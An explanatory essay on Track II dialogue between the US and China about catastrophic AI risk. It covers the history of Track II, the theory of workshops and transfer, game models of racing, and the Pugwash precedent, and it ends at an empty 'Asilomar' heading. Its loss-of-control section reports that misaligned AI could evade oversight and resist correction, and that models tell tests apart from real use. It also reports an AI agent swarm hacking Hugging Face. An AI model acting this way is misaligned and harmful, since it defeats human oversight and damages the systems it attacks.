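# Track II Dialogue on AI Safety and Catastrophic AI Risk

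## What Track II dialogue is and why it is used for AI risk

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of people from countries or groups at odds with one another, who speak for themselves and not for their governments. Think tanks and universities run most of these dialogues, usually in private. The dialogues have covered subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) since around 2019. Since 2023, some have dealt mainly with catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale. Many of these bring together American and Chinese participants, because the two countries build the most capable systems and their governments do not trust each other.

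A government can use Track II meetings to float ideas before negotiating them formally. In 2022, China broke off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. "We floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues," said Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report of September 2026. The ideas concerned the level at which the military talks might resume and the topics they might cover. The Americans then negotiated over these ideas through formal channels, and in 2023 the two presidents agreed to restart the talks. Beran was involved in these events, and her account does not establish how much the unofficial discussions contributed to the agreement.

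Some Track II meetings now focus on AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. Sacks told NPR that people in these meetings talk more candidly about sensitive issues and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

### The three tracks

Diplomats number the tracks by who takes part. In Track I, diplomats, ministers or heads of state hold official talks with their counterparts and can commit their states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, classes most United Nations negotiations as Track I. In Track II, no participant represents a government. In Track 1.5, some serving officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts. NTI's example is a US-Chinese dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran until 2019 and included active and retired officials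 and officers, as well as think-tank staff. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, makes the same distinctions and adds that officials can use Track 1.5 to try out a policy idea before it enters the official process.

In practice, the tracks are not always distinct. If serving officials attended the meeting where Beran's ideas came up, it was strictly Track 1.5. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) also classifies a dialogue as Track 1.5 when private participants act under something close to government instructions. This matters for AI dialogues with China because Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than the Americans they meet, which may limit what the Chinese participants can say. A dialogue can also change track. The talks behind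 the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as an official negotiation.

### Origin and definition

Track II dialogue was in use before it had that name. In the 1960s John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat, used it in a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Burton thought officials were useless for this because they come to defend positions. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), he looked instead for "influentials", people close to power who did not make the decisions themselves.

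The term "Track II" came from the American diplomat Joseph Montville. *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article mostly about the psychology of violent conflict, introduced it simply to distinguish unofficial efforts from official diplomacy, or Track One. As Montville quoted it in *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), the article defined Track II as unofficial, unstructured and always open-minded, and based on the assumption that goodwill and reason can ease a conflict. Later writers often credit the 1981 article with a drier definition, in which members of adversarial groups interact informally to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise resources to help resolve a conflict. Fraser cites that definition to a Montville text of 1991.

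Work on AI dialogues tends to rely on Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, who runs and studies Track II meetings. *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015) contains his plainest definition, which describes Track II as a method of unofficially bringing together influential people from different sides of a conflict to discuss the issues and jointly develop new ideas for managing or resolving it. Jones thinks the word "diplomacy" was a mistake, because only people who represent a state can practise diplomacy. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), he also doubts that any definition can cover every case. However, most dialogues are small and informal. An impartial third party often guides them, and the participants meet repeatedly and step back from official positions.

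AI fits this definition a little awkwardly. The United States and China are rivals, but an AI catastrophe is a danger to both rather than a dispute between them. In *Arms Control in the Middle East* (Vignard, Jones and colleagues, 2008), Jones questioned how much of the research on Track II applies to talks about the security of a whole region, since most of it concerns specific disputes between two parties. The same caution applies to using lessons from this research for AI.

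Track II dialogue can look like lobbying or unauthorised diplomacy. A lobbyist seeks a particular decision for a client. Track II participants hope to influence their own governments when they return home, but they are not supposed to negotiate for anyone during the dialogue. Private negotiation with a foreign government can be illegal under American law. Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799, after a Dr Logan went to Paris on his own initiative to discuss relations with France. The Act sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for unauthorised dealings meant to influence a foreign government in a dispute with the United States.

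Academic conferences are harder to tell apart from Track II, and Johnny Walsh of USIP observes that exchanges that have always taken place are now often called Track II. The two differ in their purpose and in who is invited. Former US Secretary of State George Shultz writes in his foreword to Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that Track II discussions are not "academic", and that the participants must be people others will listen to when they come home with controversial ideas.

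A secret back channel is official diplomacy conducted out of public view, in which governments choose the participants and give them instructions. Writing in *Canadian Government Executive*, Jones insists on distinguishing back channels from Track II, because confusing the two feeds suspicions that a Track II meeting has struck secret deals. Others use the term more loosely, including USIP, which applies "back channel" to unofficial dialogue.

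### Catastrophic AI risk

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. It drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The catastrophic risks that Track II dialogues discuss come mostly from malicious use and malfunctions.

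Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Both governments worry that a non-state group could use AI to develop a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

In an accident, AI causes damage that nobody intended, either because a system fails or because people rely on it for something it cannot do. In an extreme case, a military system could misread an opponent's movements and help push two nuclear powers into a war neither wanted. R. David Edelman, who takes part in a US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security, speaks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) of "sleepwalking" into a conflict.

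Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Developers train a model on very large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they wanted. Researchers call such a system misaligned. Operators can retrain a weak misaligned system or switch it off, but a more capable one might evade oversight and resist correction. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. How likely any of this is remains uncertain. They describe some of the risks they cover as already causing harm and others as uncertain but potentially severe.

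A government can regulate companies in its own country and a company can test its own models, but neither controls what developers elsewhere release, and the damage from those releases can spread. In July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Hugging Face could not have prevented the attack by being careful with its own models.

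Competition adds to the difficulty. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that resources a developer spends on safety cannot also go toward making its systems more capable, and that some safety techniques make a system less capable in certain ways. A developer who takes more care than its rivals may therefore fall behind them. If American and Chinese developers each expect the other to cut corners, both have a reason to do so, even if both would prefer that neither did. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If, for illustration, each of ten developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and no single developer could reduce that figure by much.

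Some people in the field think falling behind is itself dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026 and wrote in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. The Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously, but it objects to measures that could stop China from catching up. Given these positions, neither side is likely to slow down alone.

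### Why the talks are unofficial

The US and Chinese governments could discuss AI risk directly, but they seldom have. In September 2026, Kimmel wrote in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that two years had passed since their last AI safety dialogue. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls earlier official efforts in which the two sides ended up airing grievances or talks broke down over unrelated issues. Ryan Hass, another former US official, calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas. The governments have since announced a new dialogue, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents' September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

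Unofficial groups can keep meeting during such gaps. Hass and Edelman's dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, has continued for seven years, through two changes of American administration. Edelman says that mutual interest rather than trust holds it together, and that wider disputes between the two countries still hinder it.

Another reason to use Track II dialogue is that the people who build and test the most capable models work largely in companies and universities. Edelman says from experience that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and depend on outsiders for both. Intergovernmental meetings generally leave out companies and civil society, but the organisation that sets up an unofficial meeting (the convenor) can invite whoever understands the problem.

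Governments can also disown whatever comes out of Track II talks, which Edelman calls "total deniability". Participants can work through a possible limit on AI and find out what the other side would object to, while both governments remain free to ignore the result. When Shultz was in office, he more than once had American officials tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a Track II initiative. He was wary of such talks then, and came to support them only after he left government, as a way to explore ideas "without committing anyone to anything". This freedom is also a drawback, because an agreement reached in Track II binds nobody.

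Track II dialogue on AI only partly resembles the Cold War precedent that advocates often cite, when American and Soviet scientists met unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons. States owned the nuclear weapons, and a government that accepted a limit could order its armed forces to observe it. Private firms build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, with considerable help from universities. No state has a monopoly on it, as Edelman stresses. Two presidents who agreed on a limit would have to impose it on companies, and would probably need those companies' expertise to tell whether anyone was breaking it.

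That is a strong argument for including company staff, but Guest and Williams note that developers may keep employees away for fear that they reveal what the firm has achieved. The contrast with nuclear arms is also weaker in China. In 2023 Guest and colleagues described the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as both a quasi-governmental organisation and a leading developer of frontier models.

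### Three families of dialogue

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, and their participants vary widely. Some dialogues bring together scientists, most with a technical background in AI, to discuss how advanced systems might escape human control and which safeguards would prevent it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the main example.

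Security and policy experts, including former officials and think-tank scholars, have their own dialogues, such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua. Its participants are concerned with AI in national security, and above all with how AI might cause an escalation that neither government intended.

Open roundtables are broader, multistakeholder dialogues in which researchers, companies, civil society and officials take part on equal terms. When serving officials participate, the meetings are not strictly Track II.

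## How unofficial talks could change what governments and companies do

Participants in a Track II dialogue cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, so a meeting matters only through what happens afterwards. Researchers use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas, information or relationships from an unofficial dialogue to decision-makers. A dialogue on AI could give participants an idea that both sides developed together, or a better understanding of how the other side reasons and what limits it. It could also give them personal ties they can use in a crisis, or let them show the public that experts on both sides share a concern. Each of these outcomes depends on different events after the meeting, and a format that suits one can hinder another.

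### Kelman's problem-solving workshop

Much of the theory comes from Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard who ran unofficial meetings between Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s. He took the method from John Burton, and in 1966 sat on Burton's panel of social scientists at a London meeting on the Cyprus conflict. *Interactive Problem Solving* (Kelman, 2010) compares the problem-solving workshop to a carpenter's workshop, where the parties make ideas and insights to take home to the political debate in their own societies.

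A typical workshop had three to six people from each side and a "third party" of two to four outsiders, who guided the discussion without proposing solutions. The third party met each side separately for four or five hours before the joint sessions, which lasted a few days. Participants began by describing the situation and the range of opinion at home. Each side then explained which needs a solution would have to satisfy and which fears it would have to ease. The other side listened without arguing and summarised what it had heard, and the speakers corrected the summary.

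The third party waited until after this to ask for solutions, which had to meet both sides' needs. The group discussed political constraints later still, because Kelman found that people who start with what their societies will not accept have trouble producing new ideas. If time remained, the group looked for ways around the constraints. Most workshops did not aim for an agreement. Kelman was satisfied if participants went home with a better understanding of the other side's perspective, their own priorities and the dynamics of the conflict.

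A workshop on AI might begin with the Chinese government's objection to measures that could stop China from catching up. Participants would ask what kind of limit on dangerous systems would ease that fear, and what would convince the Americans that China was complying with it. Later sessions would consider whether either government could accept the answers.

### Transfer

Kelman wanted workshops to change the participants and to carry that change into politics, but these aims conflict. Serving officials can apply what they learn at once, but they are the least free to explore ideas. People far from power can say what they like, but few decision makers will listen to them afterwards. *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) already discussed this conflict. Kelman compromised by inviting people who had influence but usually no current office, such as parliamentarians, former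 ministers and officers, editors, and academics who advised governments.

Friendship between the two sides poses a similar problem. Participants who trust one another work better together, but those who grow too close to the other side lose credibility at home. Kelman therefore wanted the group to remain an "uneasy coalition". He wanted participants to trust that their counterparts had their own reasons for seeking a solution.

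An employee who decides how an AI company tests its models can put an idea from the talks into practice directly, which is a much shorter route than persuading a government. But the same employee may also know commercial secrets and have to speak as guardedly as an official.

Nadim Rouhana, who ran workshops with Kelman, was less confident that transfer happens. In *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, Rouhana (2000) sets three conditions for it: participants must learn something, retain it after they return home, and use it in what they say and do. He saw signs of "unlearning" even among Israelis and Palestinians who met repeatedly for years. When relations outside the workshops were bad, participants could not always apply the insights of earlier meetings to new events. Those who retained an insight had reason to keep quiet, since showing understanding for an adversary can bring accusations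 of disloyalty. Others might qualify the insight so heavily that little of it survived.

Suppose, for illustration, that an insight must pass four steps: a participant learns it, remembers it and uses it, and a decision maker accepts it. If each step had an independent chance of one half, only one insight in sixteen would pass all four. The real chances are probably linked, because a well-connected participant is more likely both to speak up and to find a listener, which is a reason to care a great deal about who attends.

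The evidence for transfer in Kelman's own field is thin. He argued that his workshops had contributed to the Oslo accords by preparing people who could negotiate, supplying ideas and improving the political atmosphere. Rouhana found no clear empirical evidence for this, and complained that most practitioners never specify what change they expect in a conflict or how it would happen. Fisher (2020), in *Transfer Effects from Problem‐Solving Workshops to Negotiations*, later divided transfer into eight components, but concedes that the exact contributions of workshops to peace processes are "likely unknowable". Organisers can still say in advance which decision they hope to affect and through whom, and observers can at least check whether ideas from the talks reached that person.

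### What must happen after the meeting

Someone has to take a jointly developed idea to an official or executive working on the problem, who must be able to adopt it without seeming to give in to a rival. Joint authorship may help, because the idea has already met the objections of people from both sides. Timing also matters, because an idea for a US-Chinese AI agreement may have to wait until the governments are ready to talk, while a company can adopt a new safety test whenever it likes. Kelman thought workshops could encourage governments to start negotiating, help them with issues not yet under negotiation, restore confidence after a breakdown, or deal with problems in carrying out an agreement. He partly blamed the failure of the 2000 Camp David summit on the lack of such preparatory work.

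Better knowledge of the other side can be useful even if the participants agree on nothing. Rouhana notes that people in a conflict tend to see the other side as all alike, and that workshops let them hear its range of opinion first-hand. This helps most where a party has few resources to study its opponent. The knowledge matters only if it corrects a belief that some decision maker holds and is still accurate when the decision is made. It can also work against cooperation. An American who learns in Beijing that Chinese developers do not intend to slow down may go home and argue for going faster.

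Personal ties may have no visible effect for years. If an AI system began attacking networks in two countries and neither government knew whether the other had ordered it, a researcher who knew a counterpart abroad could call and ask. The call would help only if both people were still close to those handling the incident, the counterpart knew something or could find out, and officials believed the message. Job changes weaken these ties over time, but they can also make them more valuable if a former participant joins the government and later has to negotiate with people from the same meetings.

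Guest and colleagues suggest that a readout, a public summary of the meeting, could make it common knowledge that experts in both countries worry about AI risk, so that each side knows this and knows that the other does too. This could help prevent either side from neglecting safety measures because it expects the other not to reciprocate. For this to work, people who did not attend must notice the readout, believe that the signatories meant what they signed, and have some reason to think that these experts influence decision-makers. Chinese participants' close ties to their government make their views harder to judge, since a signature may reveal more about what Beijing will tolerate than about what the signatory thinks.

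Publicity can also make participants more guarded. Kelman's workshops had no audience, publicity or record, so that people could try out ideas without answering for them later. Participants who know they will have to sign a public statement may start bargaining over its wording.

### Epistemic communities

Kelman's theory is about individuals who return home from the talks, whereas the political scientist Peter Haas was interested in how a whole network of experts could move several governments in the same direction. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called such a network an "epistemic community". Its members are professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. They share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards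 for judging evidence, and a policy project.

In Haas's account, governments turn to these experts because they may not know how a technical problem will affect them, and so may not know their own interests. Often a crisis prompts them to ask. The experts interpret the problem, explain the likely results of different policies, and narrow the options. Some take posts in ministries or international bodies, where their view becomes part of routine work. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments may come to define their interests in compatible ways. The special issue includes cases on the ozone layer and nuclear arms control, in which experts framed the problem early and so influenced the later negotiations.

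For AI, this would mean that American and Chinese experts could give both governments the same account of how people might lose control of a system and which safeguards would help, as well as carrying messages. Guest and colleagues hope that dialogues will build a network of this kind. But AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community by Haas's definition, which distinguishes such a community from a profession. Economists are a profession, for example, while a school such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community. AI researchers share methods and training but disagree about how likely loss of control is and what to do about it, so at most some group among them qualifies.

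Haas also expected members, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from a policy debate if the evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect. Outsiders may find it hard to apply this test to company staff, whose employers profit from some conclusions and lose from others.

Haas saw limits to expert influence. When experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue, and even a united network is constrained by how power is distributed among countries. One study in the special issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas removed from politics. AI is hardly such an area. Haas adds that consensus among experts does not make them right. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Single cases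 are a weak basis for estimating how often expert networks succeed.

### When a change of belief matters

A simple game shows when greater confidence between the two sides would help. Two AI developers each choose whether to restrain their work on a dangerous capability or race ahead, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and developer A's comes first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
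|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both restrain. But if each expects the other to race, each prefers to race too, because racing then gets it 2 and restraining gets it 0. Either outcome is stable once the developers expect it, because neither can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call this kind of outcome a Nash equilibrium and this kind of game a stag hunt.

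Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. A's average payoff from restraint is 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 4*p*. Its average payoff from racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint has the higher average payoff only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* > 2/3.

If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will show restraint, A races, even though it would most prefer mutual restraint. A dialogue that raised the figure to 70% would change A's decision without changing what A wants. An increase from 30% to 60% would not change the decision, so a dialogue could improve trust considerably with no visible result. B faces the same calculation about A. Even if A learns that B is well disposed, A should expect B to race if A thinks B still distrusts it. Common knowledge could therefore achieve more than privately reassuring one side.

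If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would pay only if 4*p* > 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* > 2, and no probability exceeds 1. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, A would race and take 5 instead of 4. B reasons in the same way, so both race and end up with 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and greater confidence in each other would not lead the developers to restrain.

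One game turns into the other when the payoff from racing alone reaches 4, the same as for mutual restraint. Even at 3.5, a developer would need to be more than 80% sure of the other's restraint to prefer restraint itself. Whether dialogue can slow an AI race therefore depends heavily on what developers think they would gain by winning. They will expect to gain little if they think they would lose control of the winning system, but a lot if they expect lasting commercial or military dominance. Technical discussion of the risks could matter more than promises if it convinced developers that they would gain less by winning than they had thought.

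### The cheap-talk objection

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk would help even in the stag hunt. Suppose A secretly plans to race. It gets 3 if B restrains and 2 if B races. If A instead plans to restrain, it gets 4 if B restrains and 0 if B races. Either way, A does better if B restrains, so A has a reason to promise restraint and B learns nothing from the promise. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

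The same difficulty affects warnings about AI. If two developers each want the other to slow down, each has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A warning is therefore more credible when the listener can repeat the experiment behind it.

A reasonable reply to Aumann is that if A expects B to believe the promise, A does best by keeping it, since 4 is better than 3. Charness notes that the economists Farrell and Rabin expected talk to produce the better outcome. Laboratory experiments partly support both views. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, found that players settled on the worse equilibrium without communication and that talk moved them towards the better one. But the effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile in games structured like Aumann's. Those players also controlled their own moves, whereas a scientist at a Track II dialogue usually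 cannot promise what a company or government will do, which makes the scientist's promise weaker still.

### What could make talk credible

A developer can back up a promise of restraint by taking a step that would not be worthwhile if it planned to race. Suppose that A publicly delays a profitable product, which lowers its payoff by 1.5. If A then raced, it would get at most 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, when it could have had at least 2 by racing without the delay. B can therefore infer that A intends to restrain. If B responds with restraint, A gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is still better than the 2 from a mutual race. Any loss between 1 and 2 would work in this stag hunt. The signal would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, because even after the delay, A would get 1 more by racing against a restrained rival than by showing restraint. A dialogue could help developers find out which steps the other side would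 regard as a sacrifice.

Verification can change the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a lone racer early enough for the other developer to join the race, leaving both with 2. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. Once *d* exceeds 1/3, this is less than the 4 each gets from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which confidence that the other will restrain matters again. Inspection also raises the payoff for a developer that restrains while the other races, from 0 to 2*d*. When *d* is 2/3, restraint is the better choice if a developer thinks the other is more than 40% likely to restrain. Track II participants could work out methods of inspection, but governments or companies would have to let the inspectors in.

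Repeated contact works by giving each side something to lose later. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann said that the theory of repeated games can explain cooperation and trust among entirely selfish players. Suppose the developers play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer that races first gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always above 1/3, the expected loss is larger than the gain. Each developer must be able to see what the other did, so repeated play still requires verification.

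Regular meetings can do something similar for the participants. Someone who gives a misleading account of a company's plans in spring may have to face the same people in autumn. But this risks the speaker's reputation, which the company may care little about. Repetition also stops working as a deterrent if a developer believes that winning the current round would put it permanently ahead, because it then has no later round to worry about.

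## Pugwash and Asilomar as precedents

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have brought scientists from rival countries together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and presents the AI scientists' meetings as a similar effort. Historians are less sure about that influence. The other common precedent is the 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California. Its effects are easier to trace, but its participants were setting rules for their own work rather than advising rival states.

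### How Pugwash began

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than expected. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone got radiation sickness from the fallout, and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the accident caused worldwide alarm about fallout, while scientists disputed official claims that it posed little danger. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that the hydrogen bomb put humanity's future in doubt, and urged scientists from East and West to meet. Nine of the eleven signatories were Nobel laureates. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of the other two, ran the resulting Pugwash conferences until 1973 and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

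Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate, offered to pay for a conference if it took place in Pugwash, the Canadian fishing village where he had a lodge. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, came in July 1957. Two of them, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn and Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had gone to the same high school, according to Thinkers Lodge Histories' *Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*.

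A committee of three Britons, an American and a Russian organised the conferences that followed and decided whom to invite. Scientists came as individuals and spent three to five days presenting papers and arguing in private, and a public statement gave the main findings. By 1962 a conference had 175 delegates from 25 countries, and organisers later added small study groups for closer analysis. A separate Soviet-American group on disarmament grew out of Pugwash. China stopped sending scientists after 1960 and resumed in 1985, according to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*.

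### The test ban

British Pugwash (2025) cites the "black box" to support its claim to have influenced the test ban. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea of sealed boxes of instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. The boxes could have detected underground explosions with fewer visits from foreign inspectors, whom Moscow suspected of spying. But governments needed the boxes for underground tests, which the 1963 treaty left legal. The idea may have helped keep negotiations going, but it does not explain the terms the governments finally agreed on.

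The case of Jerome Wiesner, an American scientist, is better evidence. The historian Paul Rubinson, writing in Kraft and Sachse's volume, recounts that Wiesner attended the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow and told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with John F. Kennedy on a test ban. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been very important in his efforts to achieve the treaty. This is the kind of transfer Kelman hoped for, but the evidence is largely Wiesner's own recollection about 25 years later.

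There were other strong reasons for a ban. The public feared fallout, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 both governments wanted to avoid another confrontation. Some research credits a different unofficial go-between, the magazine editor Norman Cousins. Scientists also disagreed about how many inspections would prevent cheating. In the same volume, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista points out that Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who had both worked on the first atomic bomb, took opposite sides.

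Trust does not seem to have persuaded Washington either. Most senators at the treaty hearings assumed that the Soviets would cheat, and conservatives accused Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow. Secretary of State Dean Rusk assured the Senate that the treaty did not rest on trust.

### How Soviet thinking on missile defence changed

American scientists came to think that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles, could make a country less safe. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 200. The defence is of little use against an attack with all 1,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 800 of the rival's missiles, it can stop the remaining 200 and escape retaliation. In a crisis, this gives the owner a reason to attack, and the rival a reason to attack before that happens. In calmer times, the rival can restore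 its ability to retaliate by building more missiles, so the defence also speeds up the arms race.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main account of how this argument reached Moscow, and Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines that account step by step. Soviet scientists had reason to find the argument strange, because the American idea was to keep both countries open to retaliation, while the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that the Soviet Union should have a defence.

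Later that year Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was more sympathetic to the American view. Two American scientists who knew him before and after this change attributed it to informal meetings in between. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel (1989) names Lev Artsimovich as another senior Soviet scientist who changed his mind, and adds that the Americans were already proposing a treaty in 1964.

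Rani thinks the Pugwash meetings probably changed minds that would otherwise have stayed the same, at least for a time. Soviet scientists could read the argument against missile defence in American journals, but there it concerned American interests. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would make the Soviet Union safer too, hear objections and try again at the next meeting. Some Soviet citizens turned against missile defence without attending Pugwash, but Evangelista considers them unusually independent thinkers.

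There is much less evidence that the scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders. They had access through personal connections and through senior colleagues whom Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders respected. At a conference in 1967, a Soviet scientist spoke for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official spoke against them, which drew the leadership's attention. But there is very little record of scientists making the case to leaders directly. And three years after Millionshchikov's change of mind, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defence against American objections when he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro in June 1967.

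The Soviet government later used the American argument in its own statements, and in 1972 it signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended sites. Soviet leaders may have used the argument to show that they were ready to negotiate, whether or not they believed it. They were also hearing it directly from American officials, who had not needed Pugwash to learn it. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists Wiesner and the future national security advisers McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger among the participants in a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty served several aims, including disarmament, stability and advantage, so the two governments could sign it without sharing a theory of arms control.

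The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had concluded that missile defence did not work, and were willing to give it up because they wanted an arms control agreement with the United States. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view, in which leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to accept limits. That implies a roughly even chance that the best-known success of Track II diplomacy would have happened without it. The dialogue passed an existing American argument to the Soviets, and Rani finds no sign that it produced a new policy idea, but still counts the case as a big win.

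Participants' claims about Pugwash's influence should be discounted somewhat. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) explain in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that he was trying to justify continued government support. Ruth Adams, a participant from the beginning, was more cautious. When asked in 1995 which encounters had influenced policy, she replied that this was not the way to put the question (*Reflections 1957-2003*).

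### What went wrong

Soviet participants had much closer ties to their government than Western participants did. The Soviet government controlled who could attend, monitored what they said and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. At least one Soviet attendee was a KGB agent. The scientists had to repeat official policy often enough to keep the Communist Party's support, while sounding independent enough for Westerners to take them seriously. But their government ties also made them useful. Evangelista notes that Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups. The imbalance in government ties that Guest and colleagues expect in AI dialogues with China could therefore help those dialogues as well as hinder them.

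The Americans were not entirely independent either. The State Department discreetly briefed some of them, and in the early 1960s it barred advisers to the US arms control agency from bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

Eaton's money caused trouble in the United States. He was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and received the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. In a 1961 report, a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd portrayed the American participants as unwitting dupes and criticized their connection with Eaton. Pugwash had already begun to distance itself from him, but it struggled to replace his money. According to the *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the American group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 and in most years made do with about half that. In 1967 a fundraiser asked Eaton for $10,000.

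Pugwash's relations with Washington worsened under President Johnson. Kennedy had sent greetings to the conferences, but in September 1964 Bundy, by then Johnson's national security adviser, refused to send any. A State Department official had warned that a message could hurt Johnson in an election year because members of Congress had criticised Pugwash. The conference that month, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, publicised a working group's opposition to an American plan for a NATO nuclear force. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson told the American group that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies. Bernard Feld, a physicist who helped run the group, answered that a small propaganda advantage for the Soviets was worth accepting in order to talk to some of Eastern Europe's most influential scientists.

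Officials were not persuaded, and further statements, many about the Vietnam War, made matters worse. In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller suggested keeping polemics to the plenary session so that they would not disrupt the working groups. This was sensible advice, because the public statements were losing the Americans goodwill at home while private conversations were changing Soviet scientists' minds.

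### Asilomar

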